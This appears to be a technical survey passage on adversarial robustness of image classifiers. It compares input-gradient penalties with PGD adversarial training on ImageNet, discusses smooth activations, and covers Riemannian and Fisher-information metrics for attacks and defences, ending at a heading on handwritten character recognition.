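Before 2024, nobody had shown that a penalty on the input gradient alone could compete with adversarial training on ImageNet. Such a penalty is harder to use on large images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that in common networks with newly initialised weights, the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient grows with the square root of the number of inputs, and in their experiments this growth persisted after training. A 224 × 224 ImageNet image has 150,528 input values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, so the norm should be about seven times as large.

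Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained an ImageNet classifier with a gradient penalty and no adversarial examples. Its robust accuracy came within five points of adversarial training, with about 60% of the compute. They traced the failure of earlier attempts mainly to the activation function, the nonlinear function each unit of a network applies to its input.

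### The objective

The training loss is

0.8 · L(x) + 1.2 · (ε/s) · ‖g‖₁

with ε = 4/255 and s = 0.225. The constant s is the standard deviation of ImageNet pixel values. Networks usually receive pixels after division by s, so a change of ε in brightness reaches the network as a change of ε/s, about 0.07.

The ℓ1 norm suits an ℓ∞ budget because it is the dual of the ℓ∞ norm, so the penalty is 1.2 times the first-order increase in loss under the strongest attack within the budget.

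Lyu's derivation gives the penalty the same weight as L. Here the weights are 0.8 for L and 1.2 for the penalty, so the penalty has 1.5 times the weight of L, as if the attacker had a budget of 6/255.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues minimised this loss by double backpropagation. They used no attacked images but did use their adversarial baseline's heavy data augmentation, which distorts images, erases patches and blends pairs of images.

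A later proof by Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, supports the choice of norm. It covers a close variant of adversarial training for networks with one hidden layer. As the budget shrinks and the data and the network grow, training yields a classifier that, among the most accurate ones, minimises the average dual norm of its gradient plus a measure of its complexity. For ℓ∞ attacks the dual norm is ℓ1, so adversarial training implicitly penalises the gradient's ℓ1 norm. In experiments with deep networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even small budgets lowered this norm considerably. The proof concerns the gradient of the classifier's output, not of the loss.

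### Accuracy and cost

The main experiment used Swin-B, a mid-sized transformer. Both robust versions started from an ordinarily trained network and were trained for 100 more epochs, which took about a week on eight GPUs. Robust accuracies were measured with AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Passes per batch | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2 | 0.75 |
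| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 5 | 1.85 |
| PGD training, 3 steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 8 | 2.94 |

The gap in robust accuracy is 0.42 points at 1/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. The adversarial network was trained only at 4/255, and training it at a smaller budget might have widened the gap at that budget. For larger budgets, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used 100-step PGD, and the gap kept growing but stayed below ten points up to 32/255.

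The penalty takes five passes because its second backward pass has to go back through both the first backward pass and the forward pass. The measured times agree closely with the number of passes.

By the same count, single-step adversarial training takes only four passes, which makes it a harder baseline to beat on compute. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran it on Swin-B with a random start, and it suffered catastrophic overfitting after epoch 43. At epoch 57 the network had 52% accuracy under FGSM but 9.78% under 100-step PGD. Just before the collapse, however, it was only 0.8 points less robust than the penalised network. Stopping single-step training at that point would have given nearly the same robustness, so the penalty's advantage is mostly stability.

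Raising the penalty's weight to 1.4 and lowering L's to 0.6 increased robust accuracy to 52.48% but reduced clean accuracy to about 76.2%. PGD training does better than this on both measures. The group also reached this setting by training the first penalised network for 30 more epochs, which brings the total computation to about four-fifths of what PGD training uses.

Part of the improvement over older penalties probably comes from the training recipe. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) introduced the recipe and measured its effect on a smaller Swin network with adversarial training. Without the extra techniques, the network had 48.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Random distortions raised this to 49.7%, blending images to 54.9%, and softer labels and averaged weights to 55.6%. The total gain of about seven points is larger than the gap between the penalty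 and PGD training on Swin-B, but no one has measured how much the penalty depends on the same techniques.

A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 gave a similar gap. With an 18-layer network and a budget of 8/255, the penalty reached 77.74% clean and 39.60% robust accuracy, against 69.81% and 42.05% for three-step PGD training. But the PGD baseline is weak, since Mądry's larger network does better on both measures. Training ran for 300 epochs, so robust overfitting may have lowered the baseline's robust accuracy.

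### Checks for gradient masking

An attack can fool a network even where the loss gradient is small, as happened with the ordinary ResNet-50 in the same paper. Ten-step PGD failed on 0.25% of the images, and on those the gradient's ℓ1 norm averaged 0.030, compared with 3,021 on the rest. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to zero, so it succeeded even on the images with tiny gradients.

The penalised Swin-B passed several tests designed to expose this kind of failure:

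- Under 100-step PGD it had 54% accuracy, and AutoAttack, which includes a search without gradients, lowered this only to 51.58%.
- Perturbations made with PGD on the adversarially trained network left it with 63.59% accuracy. A white-box attack therefore worked better than a transferred one, as it should.
- Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy by 0.02 points, and adding two further attacks lowered it by 0.08.
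- Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew.

Together these make serious masking unlikely. The group did not design a new attack for this defence, arguing that AutoAttack already covers the obvious weakness because several of its attacks do not follow the cross-entropy gradient that the penalty shrinks. They released the model and code, but no independent group appears to have published a replication of the ImageNet training.

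### Smooth and piecewise-linear activations

Most older image networks use ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. GeLU and SiLU have a similar shape, but their slopes change gradually. Swin transformers use GeLU, whereas ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, so the success on Swin-B might have come from the activation or from the rest of the design. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues separated the two as follows:

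1. They took a ResNet-50 with ordinary training and made copies in which GeLU or SiLU replaced every ReLU.
2. The replacement reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they retrained these copies for three epochs. The ReLU network had the same retraining.
3. They trained each of the three networks for 50 epochs with the penalty and, separately, with three-step PGD.
4. They kept the normalisation layers fixed throughout, so that these would not confuse the comparison.
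5. They tested all six networks with AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, robust | PGD training, clean | PGD training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GeLU raises robust accuracy by 23 points with the gradient penalty but by only one point with PGD training. With either smooth activation, the penalty comes within three points of PGD training in robust accuracy and gives slightly higher clean accuracy.

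The paper's explanation is that the penalty's own gradient is badly behaved in a ReLU network. Lowering ‖g‖₁ requires the derivative of the input gradient with respect to each weight, which depends on the second derivative of the activation. For example, suppose a unit's input is x + b = 0.1, where b is adjustable. With ReLU, the slope there is 1. Lowering b by 0.2 would switch the unit off and reduce the slope to 0, but the derivative of the slope with respect to b is zero, so the weight update doesn't reflect this. With SiLU, the same change lowers the slope from 0.55 to 0.45. The derivative of the slope is about 0.5, which correctly predicts the fall of 0.1. PGD training avoids the problem because it needs only the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, not the derivative of the loss's slope.

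The experiment is good evidence that the choice of activation matters a great deal at this penalty strength. It does not show that penalties always fail with ReLU, because the group tested only one strength on ResNet-50, with equal weights of 0.5 according to the published training settings. A weaker penalty might have preserved the ReLU network's clean accuracy. Finlay and Oberman's finite-difference penalty might also work better with ReLU, because it compares the loss at two points and so is affected by units that switch on or off between them.

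Smooth activations can help adversarial training more than this experiment suggests. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet against a single-step attack and tested it with 200-step PGD. Robust accuracy was 33.0% with ReLU and 42.3% with SiLU. To find the cause, they kept ReLU in the forward pass and used the slope of a smooth function only when computing gradients. Using this slope for the attack raised robust accuracy to 34.5%, for the weight updates to 35.8%, and for both to 36.9%. The nine-point gain from SiLU is large, although Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues describe these gains as small. Since the two groups used different recipes and attacks, their figures do not establish how much smoothness helps adversarial training in general.

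Smoother activations do not always make a network more robust. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied how sharply the activation bends and trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with three adversarial methods. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. For standard SiLU it is 0.5, so by this measure SiLU bends too gently. The study ran each setting only once and did not test gradient penalties, for which the best value may differ.

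A network's activation functions also affect how stable its explanations are. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) tested maps that show which pixels influenced a decision. Replacing ResNet-50's activations after training made these maps much harder to manipulate, but sometimes reduced accuracy considerably.

### The optimiser and the start of training

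Even with a smooth activation, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that training could collapse if they used a non-adaptive optimiser or started with too high a learning rate. An adaptive optimiser such as Adam scales each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients. This matters because the penalty starts very large and shrinks quickly, so a fixed step size that suits the later stages can be far too large at the start.

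For Swin-B they used AdamW, a variant of Adam, with half the peak learning rate of the adversarial recipe. They started the learning rate at 0.00001 and increased the penalty's weight linearly over the first five epochs. They suggest that unsuitable optimisers may have contributed to the inconclusive results of earlier work.

### From gradient norms to a rise in loss

The same paper gives the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient for published networks. It is 3,892 for an ordinary Swin-B and 37.42 after adversarial training. Multiplying the norm by the budget gives the first-order rise in loss, but the answer depends on whether the gradient refers to pixels between 0 and 1 or to pixels already divided by s, and the paper does not specify which:

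| Pixel scale | Ordinary Swin-B | Adversarially trained Swin-B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 (norm × 4/255) | 61 | 0.59 |
| Divided by s (norm × 0.07) | 271 | 2.6 |

The 0-to-1 scale is more plausible. The adversarially trained network still gets 59% of images right under ten-step PGD, which would be surprising if the attack typically raised its loss by 2.6 or more. On the 0-to-1 scale, the estimated rise in loss averages 0.17 for images where the attack fails and 1.2 for those where it succeeds.

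On either scale, the ordinary network's figure is useless as a prediction. Guessing at random among a thousand classes gives a loss of 6.9, while a rise of 61 would put the probability of the correct label near 10⁻²⁷. The estimate assumes a constant gradient all the way to the edge of the budget, but an ordinary network's gradient changes almost as soon as the input moves.

Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, moved ImageNet pictures in a fixed direction and recorded when the network's internal representation departed from its linear prediction by more than 10%. In networks without adversarial training, the median distance in random directions was 0.05 to 0.31 of a grey level (one of the 255 steps of brightness). In the most sensitive direction the departure came much sooner, and at about one grey level the squared length of the actual change in the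 representation was at most 3.2% of the linear prediction. By comparison, an attack at 4/255 moves pixels by up to four grey levels.

Adversarial training did not extend this range. In ResNet-50 networks trained with ℓ2 attacks, the median departure point stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 of a grey level in random directions, while the predicted response became much smaller. Farther out, the actual response exceeded the prediction by up to a factor of 658 in squared length. These measurements concern internal representations, so they do not translate directly into loss, but they suggest that the first-order estimate is far too high for an ordinary network and too low for a robust one.

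### Where the penalised network falls behind

The penalised network's loss curved surprisingly little around each image, given that the penalty applies only at the training image itself. On test images, the largest curvature of the loss averaged about 10⁶ for the ordinary Swin-B, 0.79 for the penalised one and 0.75 for the adversarially trained one. The average ℓ2 norm of the gradient was 0.31 for both robust networks.

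The two networks differ a short distance from the clean images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared them along the straight line from each image to its attacked version, generated with five-step PGD. Very close to the image, the adversarially trained network had the higher loss. Farther along, the penalised network's gradient and curvature rose faster, and its loss became higher. The researchers suggest that the penalised network overfits to clean images, which would explain why its statistics on those images look as good as the more robust network's.

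Spreading the penalty over a neighbourhood helped only slightly. Penalising the gradient at images with Gaussian noise for ten further epochs raised robust accuracy from 51.66% to 52.04%. Random noise rarely points in the direction of an attack, so the gradient along that direction remains largely unconstrained. Penalising the gradient at attacked images for one epoch raised the PGD-trained network's robust accuracy from 56.12% to 56.49%. This version again needs an attack for every image, which removes the saving in computation.

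At each training step, the method in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) recomputes a small set of directions to which the network is most sensitive, without using input gradients. For a network with 784 inputs, seven such directions accounted for about two-thirds of the effect of adversarial perturbations. White-box attacks on the resulting network were more effective than transferred ones, which is evidence against gradient masking. However, the network's input is much smaller than an ImageNet image.

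### Gradients that follow edges

Robust networks also tend to have larger gradients at an image's edges than in its flat regions. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the correlation between the size of the gradient at each pixel and the strength of the image's edges there. It was +0.57 for both robust networks and −0.44 for the ordinary Swin-B, whose gradients tended to be larger in flat regions.

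To test whether this pattern contributes to robustness, they trained a network to have it, with no penalty on the size of the gradient:

1. Compute an edge map by filtering the image for horizontal and vertical changes in brightness, squaring the results and adding them.
2. Pick a class at random, favouring those the network considers likely.
3. Compute the gradient of that class's score with respect to the pixels.
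4. Reward the network when this gradient points in the same direction as the edge map, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them.

After 128 epochs, the network had 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 62% of the robust accuracy from PGD training. The paper concludes that robustness is a direct result of gradients resembling the image, and expresses the hope that someone can design an architecture that relies on edges and is robust after ordinary training.

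The result shows that a training goal with no explicit limit on the gradient's size can produce substantial robustness. It is less certain that aligning the gradient with edges caused the robustness, because training may have reduced the gradient's size or curvature anyway. Two other versions failed. Aligning the gradient of the loss with the edges made no progress in 27 epochs. Aligning only the absolute values of the class gradient produced edge-like maps, but the network was not robust, because the gradient's sign flipped from pixel to pixel. In the successful version, the edge map is never negative, so matching it also discourages those flips. The smoother gradient may account for much of the robustness.

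## Riemannian adversarial training and its relatives

An ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget measures perturbations the same way on every image, so a change of a given length counts the same whether it darkens a patch of empty background or adds the strokes that turn a 3 into an 8. A *Riemannian metric* replaces the fixed norm with a matrix G at each image, so that a step in one direction can count as longer than an equal step in another. *Generalized Adversarial Training in Riemannian Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019; not the group behind TRADES) built adversarial training on this idea. Huang had also worked with Lyu on the 2015 family of gradient penalties, and a metric extends their derivation to measures of length that no ℓp norm can express.

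### The worst perturbation under a metric

Under G, the squared length of δ is δᵀGδ, the sum of G_ij·δ_i·δ_j over all pairs of pixels. G must be symmetric and positive definite, so every nonzero perturbation has a positive length. The diagonal entries determine the length of a change to a single pixel, and the off-diagonal entries increase or decrease the length when two pixels change together. For example, if G for two neighbouring pixels has 1 on the diagonal and −0.8 elsewhere, raising both pixels by 0.1 has length 0.063, while raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 has length 0.19. The ℓ2 norm gives both changes a length of 0.14.

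The attacker wants the largest g·δ with δᵀGδ ≤ ε². A change of variables turns this into the ordinary ℓ2 problem:

1. Let u = G^(1/2)δ, where G^(1/2) is the symmetric positive definite matrix whose square is G. The constraint becomes ‖u‖_2 ≤ ε.
2. The quantity to maximise becomes (G^(−1/2)g)·u.
3. The best u has length ε and points along G^(−1/2)g.
4. Converting back to pixels gives

δ = ε · G⁻¹g / √(gᵀG⁻¹g)

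The first-order rise in loss is g·δ = ε√(gᵀG⁻¹g), which is the gradient penalty for this metric. The square root is the dual norm of the gradient. If G is the identity matrix, δ points along g and the penalty is ε‖g‖_2, the p = 2 case that Lyu and colleagues preferred.

For example, let g = (3, −4), ε = 0.1, and let G have 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A change to the second pixel now counts double. G⁻¹g is (3, −1) and gᵀG⁻¹g is 9 + 4 = 13, so

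| Limit on δ | Best δ | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 length of 0.1 | (0.06, −0.08) | 0.50 |
| Length of 0.1 under G | (0.083, −0.028) | 0.36 |

The ℓ2 perturbation has length 0.17 under G, which exceeds the budget. Shrinking it to fit reduces the rise to 0.29, less than the 0.36 that an attacker who accounts for the metric can achieve.

### What second-order information could mean

According to the paper's abstract, the Riemannian method uses second-order information to find the steepest direction of the loss, takes about as long as traditional adversarial training, and outperforms it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The abstract does not define the metric or give any accuracies, attacks or budgets. The choice of metric matters a great deal because it can reverse the direction in which second-order information pushes the perturbation.

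The Hessian H of the loss can serve as the metric. Every perturbation of the maximum size ε then has the same second-order term, ½δᵀHδ = ½ε², so the formula for δ is exact when the loss is quadratic. This perturbation makes small changes in directions where the loss curves strongly.

Another is to keep the ℓ2 budget and maximise g·δ + ½δᵀHδ. The solution satisfies

(μI − H)δ = g

where μ is larger than every eigenvalue of H and makes the length of δ equal to ε. This perturbation favours directions with high curvature, since curvature raises the loss. If the G of the example is the Hessian, the best δ is about (0.058, −0.082). It moves the second pixel almost three times as far as the perturbation under the Hessian metric does.

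Ma's (2025) Second-Order Adversarial Regularizer (SOAR) is a defence that uses the second-order expansion without a metric. It imitates the effect of training on perturbed images without generating them.

*Generalized Adversarial Training in Riemannian Space* also proves that its method finds a descent direction for the loss. Any positive definite metric G gives a similar guarantee, because gᵀG⁻¹g is positive whenever the gradient g is not zero, so a small enough step along G⁻¹g raises the loss and the opposite step lowers it. The guarantee is therefore no reason to prefer one such metric to another. The Hessian needs a correction to provide it, because a network's loss often curves downwards or not at all in some directions.

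The claim about computing time implies a shortcut for computing G⁻¹g. For one CIFAR-10 image, G has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, about 9.4 million. For an ImageNet image it has 22.7 billion, which take up 91 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. There are several ways to avoid inverting such a matrix. If G is diagonal, computing G⁻¹g takes one division per pixel value. If G is a multiple of the identity plus a low-rank matrix, only a small matrix needs inverting. An iterative solver needs only products of G with vectors, which for many metrics take a few extra passes through the network.

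### How strong the evidence is

The Riemannian paper came out in 2019 and AutoAttack in 2020, so the paper's reported advantage was measured against older attacks. The method does not seem to have become a reference point, even for its own authors. *A Survey of Robust Adversarial Training in Pattern Recognition* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2022) derives the ℓp penalties at length, but cites the Riemannian paper only within a group of references and leaves it out of its table of defences.

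Two of the same researchers soon tried another way to improve on ℓ2 adversarial training, with a new co-author and the same three datasets. Zhang, Huang and Xu (2019), in *On Model Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, went back to the ℓ2 ball and objected that adversarial training lowers the loss only at the worst point it finds, which may leave other dangerous points nearby. They added a penalty on the size of the gradient over the whole ball B around the image:

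λ · ∫_B ‖g‖_2 dV

They call the integral the energy of the loss. If it is zero, the loss is constant throughout the ball and a correctly classified image has no adversarial examples there. Lowering the energy doesn't always mean that more of the ball is classified correctly, although they state that it does. Suppose an image has a single pixel and there are two classes, so an error requires a loss above 0.69. If the loss rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and falls back five times across the ball, the energy is 4 and there are no errors. If it rises once from 0.1 to 1, the energy is only 0.9 but there are errors.

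The integral also gives little weight to the few directions an attacker would choose. In 3,072 dimensions, half of the ball's volume lies in the outermost 0.023% of its radius, and the direction from the centre to a random point there is almost at right angles to the gradient. This fits the very small gain that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later got from penalising the gradient at noisy images. Zhang, Huang and Xu report that their method was the most robust of those they compared, but their tests also predate AutoAttack.

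### Fisher information as a metric on pixels

The most common source of a metric is the network itself. The Fisher information metric measures a change by how much it alters the output probabilities. It appears in work on robustness in three separate roles:

- As a metric on the pixels, it shows which perturbations change the output most. Attacks use it this way.
- As a distance between two sets of output probabilities, it can serve as the stability term of a training loss.
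- As a norm on the weights, it measures how complex a network is.

For the pixel metric, let p be the vector of output probabilities and J the Jacobian of the class scores with respect to the pixels. Then

F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal. For small δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs before and after the perturbation is about ½δᵀFδ. The 2018 poster for *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* calls this a pullback, because the Jacobian carries a metric on the outputs back to the pixels.

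F is never positive definite for a classifier with fewer classes than pixels. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the middle matrix has rank at most C − 1 for C classes, and the rank of F is also at most C − 1. For CIFAR-10, F has rank at most 9 in 3,072 dimensions, so a perturbation has zero length under F in at least 3,063 independent directions. F therefore has no inverse, and a budget δᵀFδ ≤ ε² does not limit the perturbation's size in those directions.

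Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2019), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, avoid the inverse by swapping the roles of the two measures. They bound the ℓ2 norm of δ by ε and maximize δᵀFδ. The solution is the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue, scaled to length ε. That eigenvalue indicates how vulnerable the network is at the image. They also use the eigenvalues to detect adversarial examples.

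This attack does not use the correct label, and it can differ sharply from an attack along the loss gradient. Consider two pixels and three classes with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, where the first class is correct. The first class's score is constant, the second class's score rises by 1 per unit of the first pixel, and the third's rises by 2 per unit of the second pixel. The gradient of the loss is (0.08, 0.04), while the first eigenvector of F is (0.45, −0.89), at right angles to it. These are the distances at which a straight step first changes the network's answer:

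| Direction | Distance to an error |
|---|---|
| Loss gradient | 2.71 |
| First eigenvector | 5.41 |
| First eigenvector, reversed | 2.13 |
| Best possible direction | 1.90 |

The reversed eigenvector beats the gradient, although the loss does not rise along it at first. The gradient favours the second class because that class is currently more probable than the third, but the third class's score can rise twice as fast. F gives the same length to a step and its reverse, so the attacker has to try both. The comparison is between single steps, whereas PGD would recompute the gradient along the way and could turn towards the third class as it became more probable.

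### A path with two steps

Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022), in *Adversarial attacks on neural networks through canonical Riemannian foliations*, start from the directions in which F gives zero length. At every MNIST image, these make up at least 775 of the 784 directions. They join into curved surfaces on which the network's output stays the same. The surfaces fill the space of images like the pages of a book, an arrangement called a foliation. An attacker gains nothing by moving along a surface, and so has to cross from one to the next as quickly as possible.

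The curvature changes the best direction along the way. The group's two-step spectral attack approximates the shortest path under F with two straight segments. The first follows Zhao's eigenvector, and the second corrects the direction for curvature.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Tron and colleagues found their attack more efficient than Zhao's at every budget, as expected, since it corrects the direction halfway. They report the same advantage over AutoAttack, which is much more surprising and, by Athalye and colleagues' reasoning, may mean that AutoAttack did not work properly on those networks. The result supports the claim that curvature matters to an attacker, but it is weaker evidence that two well-chosen steps can replace a standard test.

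### Why the network's own metric makes a poor budget

A defender could make F invertible, most simply by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix, and then use the result as G in the formula for the worst perturbation. But this leaves a deeper problem, which appears even in logistic regression.

Let P be the probability of the correct label and w the weights that favour it. The input gradient is −(1−P)w, and the Fisher metric is F = P(1−P)wwᵀ. Under the budget δᵀFδ ≤ ε², the attacker can change the score w·δ by at most ε/√(P(1−P)). Multiplying by 1−P gives the first-order rise in loss:

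ε · √((1−P)/P)

The weights cancel because doubling the network's sensitivity to its pixels halves the size of the perturbations that the budget allows. The penalty therefore depends only on the network's confidence. The same formula holds for any number of classes, provided the attacker can change the differences between class scores independently.

Adding the identity matrix to F brings the weights back, but only while they are small. These are the penalties per unit of ε at P = 0.9:

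| Length of w | ℓ2 penalty | F alone | F + I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.333 | 0.096 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.333 | 0.316 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Between the last two rows, the network becomes ten times as sensitive, but the corrected penalty rises by only about 5%. The penalty therefore has the least effect on the most sensitive networks.

Training on perturbed images with δ held fixed would still shrink w at each step. The budget would then grow to match, so the next perturbation would change the score by as much as before. A metric taken from a separate, frozen network would avoid this problem, but its budget would reflect the other network's weaknesses. A metric that adapts to the network is therefore not automatically a better measure of how dangerous a perturbation is. This doesn't settle how well the 2019 Riemannian method works, since its metric may not be the Fisher metric.

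Robustness under a metric also has to be converted before anyone can compare it with a standard figure. If a classifier withstands every δ with δᵀGδ ≤ ε², it withstands every perturbation of ℓ2 length up to

ε / √λ_max

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of G. In the two-pixel example with eigenvalues 1 and 4, a budget of 0.1 under G guarantees only 0.05 in ℓ2. In the last row of the table, λ_max is 901 and the same budget guarantees 0.0033.

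Enlarging the budget to compensate makes the perturbations too large in other directions. To guarantee the common CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 in ℓ2, ε would have to be 15. In the directions where the eigenvalue is 1, the attacker could then make perturbations of length 15, enough to change each of the 3,072 values by 27% of the brightness range. Many such changes would alter what the picture shows, so no classifier should be expected to ignore them.

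### A distance between outputs

Picot and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, leave the pixel budget alone and apply the geometry to the outputs. Their method, FIRE, resembles TRADES but measures the difference between the clean and attacked outputs with the Fisher–Rao distance. This is the length of the shortest path between two probability vectors p and q under the Fisher metric:

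2 · arccos(Σ √(p_i q_i))

The sum is 1 when the two vectors are the same, so the distance is then zero. The distance can never exceed π, whereas the Kullback–Leibler divergence has no upper limit. The difference shows when an attack is very successful. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image:

| Probability after the attack | Fisher–Rao distance | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
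|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| 0.001 | 2.43 | 5.89 |
| 0.000001 | 2.50 | 12.11 |

In the last two rows, the network is wrong with near certainty. The divergence doubles between them while the distance hardly changes, so a few badly misclassified images have less influence on training with FIRE.

For a small perturbation δ, the squared distance is about δᵀFδ and the divergence is about half that, so the two measures are almost interchangeable. With a small ℓ2 budget, the worst perturbation for either is the eigenvector in Zhao's attack, and the stability term grows with the largest eigenvalue of F. TRADES therefore already uses the Fisher metric on pixels implicitly, and it avoids the cancellation in logistic regression because its budget is a fixed norm.

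FIRE improved clean and robust accuracy together by up to one percentage point and reduced training time by 20% compared with the best competing methods. The shorter training time may be more useful than the accuracy gain, which is small next to the gain TRADES gets from early stopping.

### A norm on the weights

*Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization* (Yin and Ruan, 2024) applies Fisher information to the weights θ. The squared Fisher–Rao norm is the average of (θ·∇L)² over the data, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. It measures how quickly the loss changes when all the weights grow in proportion.

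For a ReLU network without bias terms, this norm takes a surprisingly simple form. If the network has k layers of weights, multiplying all of them by c multiplies every class score by c^k. It follows that

θ·∇L = k · (Σ p_i z_i − z_y)

where z_i are the class scores and z_y is the score of the correct class. With three classes, scores of 2, 0 and 0 and the first class correct, the bracket is 0.787 × 2 − 2 = −0.43. A norm over millions of weights thus depends only on the scores and the number of layers.

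Yin and Ruan used the Fisher–Rao norm to bound a network's complexity. They found that a quantity derived from the norm closely tracks the difference in loss between adversarially and ordinarily trained networks, especially at the beginning and end of training. Their method, Logit-Oriented Adversarial Training (LOAT), therefore regularises the class scores (logits). It improved several existing methods, including PGD training and TRADES, with little extra computation. LOAT supplements adversarial training, so it still needs an attack to generate training images. The Fisher–Rao norm does not measure distances between images, so LOAT's results are no evidence for or against a metric on pixels.

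*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also uses the word "Riemannian" in a way that can mislead. It combines adversarial examples with Riemannian sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that searches for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. "Riemannian" here refers to the curved spaces in which the network's internal features lie. The method aims to recognise images unlike those in the training set, even under attack, rather than to measure δ differently.

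### Metrics taken from the data

Other methods take their preferred directions from the images or from known attacks. *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization* (2018) shapes a gradient penalty with the covariance matrix Σ of adversarial perturbations, which records how strongly each pixel tends to change and which pixels change together. A quadratic penalty of this kind has the form

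gᵀΣg

If Σ = ε²G⁻¹, this is the square of the metric penalty ε√(gᵀG⁻¹g). In the two-pixel example, Σ has 0.01 and 0.0025 on its diagonal and the penalty is 0.13, the square of 0.36. Starting from Σ instead of G removes the need for an inverse, so Σ can have low rank. The weakness is that Σ describes the perturbations of a particular attack on a particular network, and an attacker can choose different perturbations.

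*TART* (Yi, Lai and Li, 2024) assumes that natural images lie on a thin curved surface, the *data manifold*. A perturbation has a tangential component, along the surface, and a normal component, which leaves it. Yi and colleagues argue that training on examples with large normal components changes the decision boundary considerably and lowers accuracy on clean images, even though natural images never appear off the surface. TART estimates the tangent direction and uses it to give a larger perturbation budget to training examples that stay closer to the surface.

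A metric could encode the same preference. If G multiplies squared lengths by 1 along the surface and by 100 at right angles to it, the attacker can move ten times as far along the surface as away from it. But a real attacker has no reason to stay near natural images. A network trained mainly on tangential perturbations must still be tested against ordinary ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks, and any gain in clean accuracy counts only if robust accuracy holds up under them.

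Qian and colleagues describe further defences that try to take the data manifold into account. Feature scattering perturbs a batch of images, without using their labels, so that their internal features as a group move as far as possible from the originals. Manifold adversarial training fits a mixture of Gaussians to the features and penalises the largest change that a small perturbation can cause in the mixture and in the output. Adversarial Training with Latent Distribution (ATLD) trains a second network, a discriminator, to tell natural images from perturbed ones, and uses it to choose the perturbations.

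Feature scattering did very well against FGSM, PGD and an older optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner, but Qian and colleagues report that its robustness fell substantially under AutoAttack and another later attack. It generates its training perturbations without using the labels, so they may not resemble those of an attacker trying to cause a particular mistake.

At test time, ATLD also shifts every incoming image in the direction that makes the discriminator more confident that the image is natural. Qian and colleagues report that this improves results even against the stronger attacks. A fair test would need an adaptive attack on the shift and the classifier together.

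## Isolated characters: handwritten Chinese, digits and letters

PGD and adversarial training apply unchanged to images of single characters. Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2022) tried both on handwritten Chinese in *Adversarial attack and defence on handwritten Chinese character recognition*. They knew of no earlier work on attacks against handwritten Chinese recognition. They attacked a widely used recognition network with PGD on CASIA-HWDB, a standard collection of handwritten characters, and its accuracy fell severely. Training the network on adversarial examples significantly raised its accuracy under attack.

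The paper's abstract gives no accuracies, budgets or step counts, so it is unclear how robust the trained network was or how much clean accuracy it lost. Huang, one of the authors, had worked on both gradient penalties and Riemannian metrics, but the abstract mentions neither, so the study is evidence only about PGD training.

Chinese has far more classes than the usual test sets. CASIA-OLHWDB 1.1, a related collection of recorded pen movements, covers 3,755 characters from 300 writers. If each writer wrote each character once, there are 300 samples per class, compared with 6,000 training images per digit in MNIST. The large loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 suggests a large loss for Chinese too, though the plain backgrounds of handwritten characters should make the task easier.

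*Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026) attacks recognisers trained on those pen recordings. The recognisers take a sequence of coordinates as input, so the attacker alters the path of the pen, and a limit on pixel brightness does not apply.

### Thresholding on MNIST

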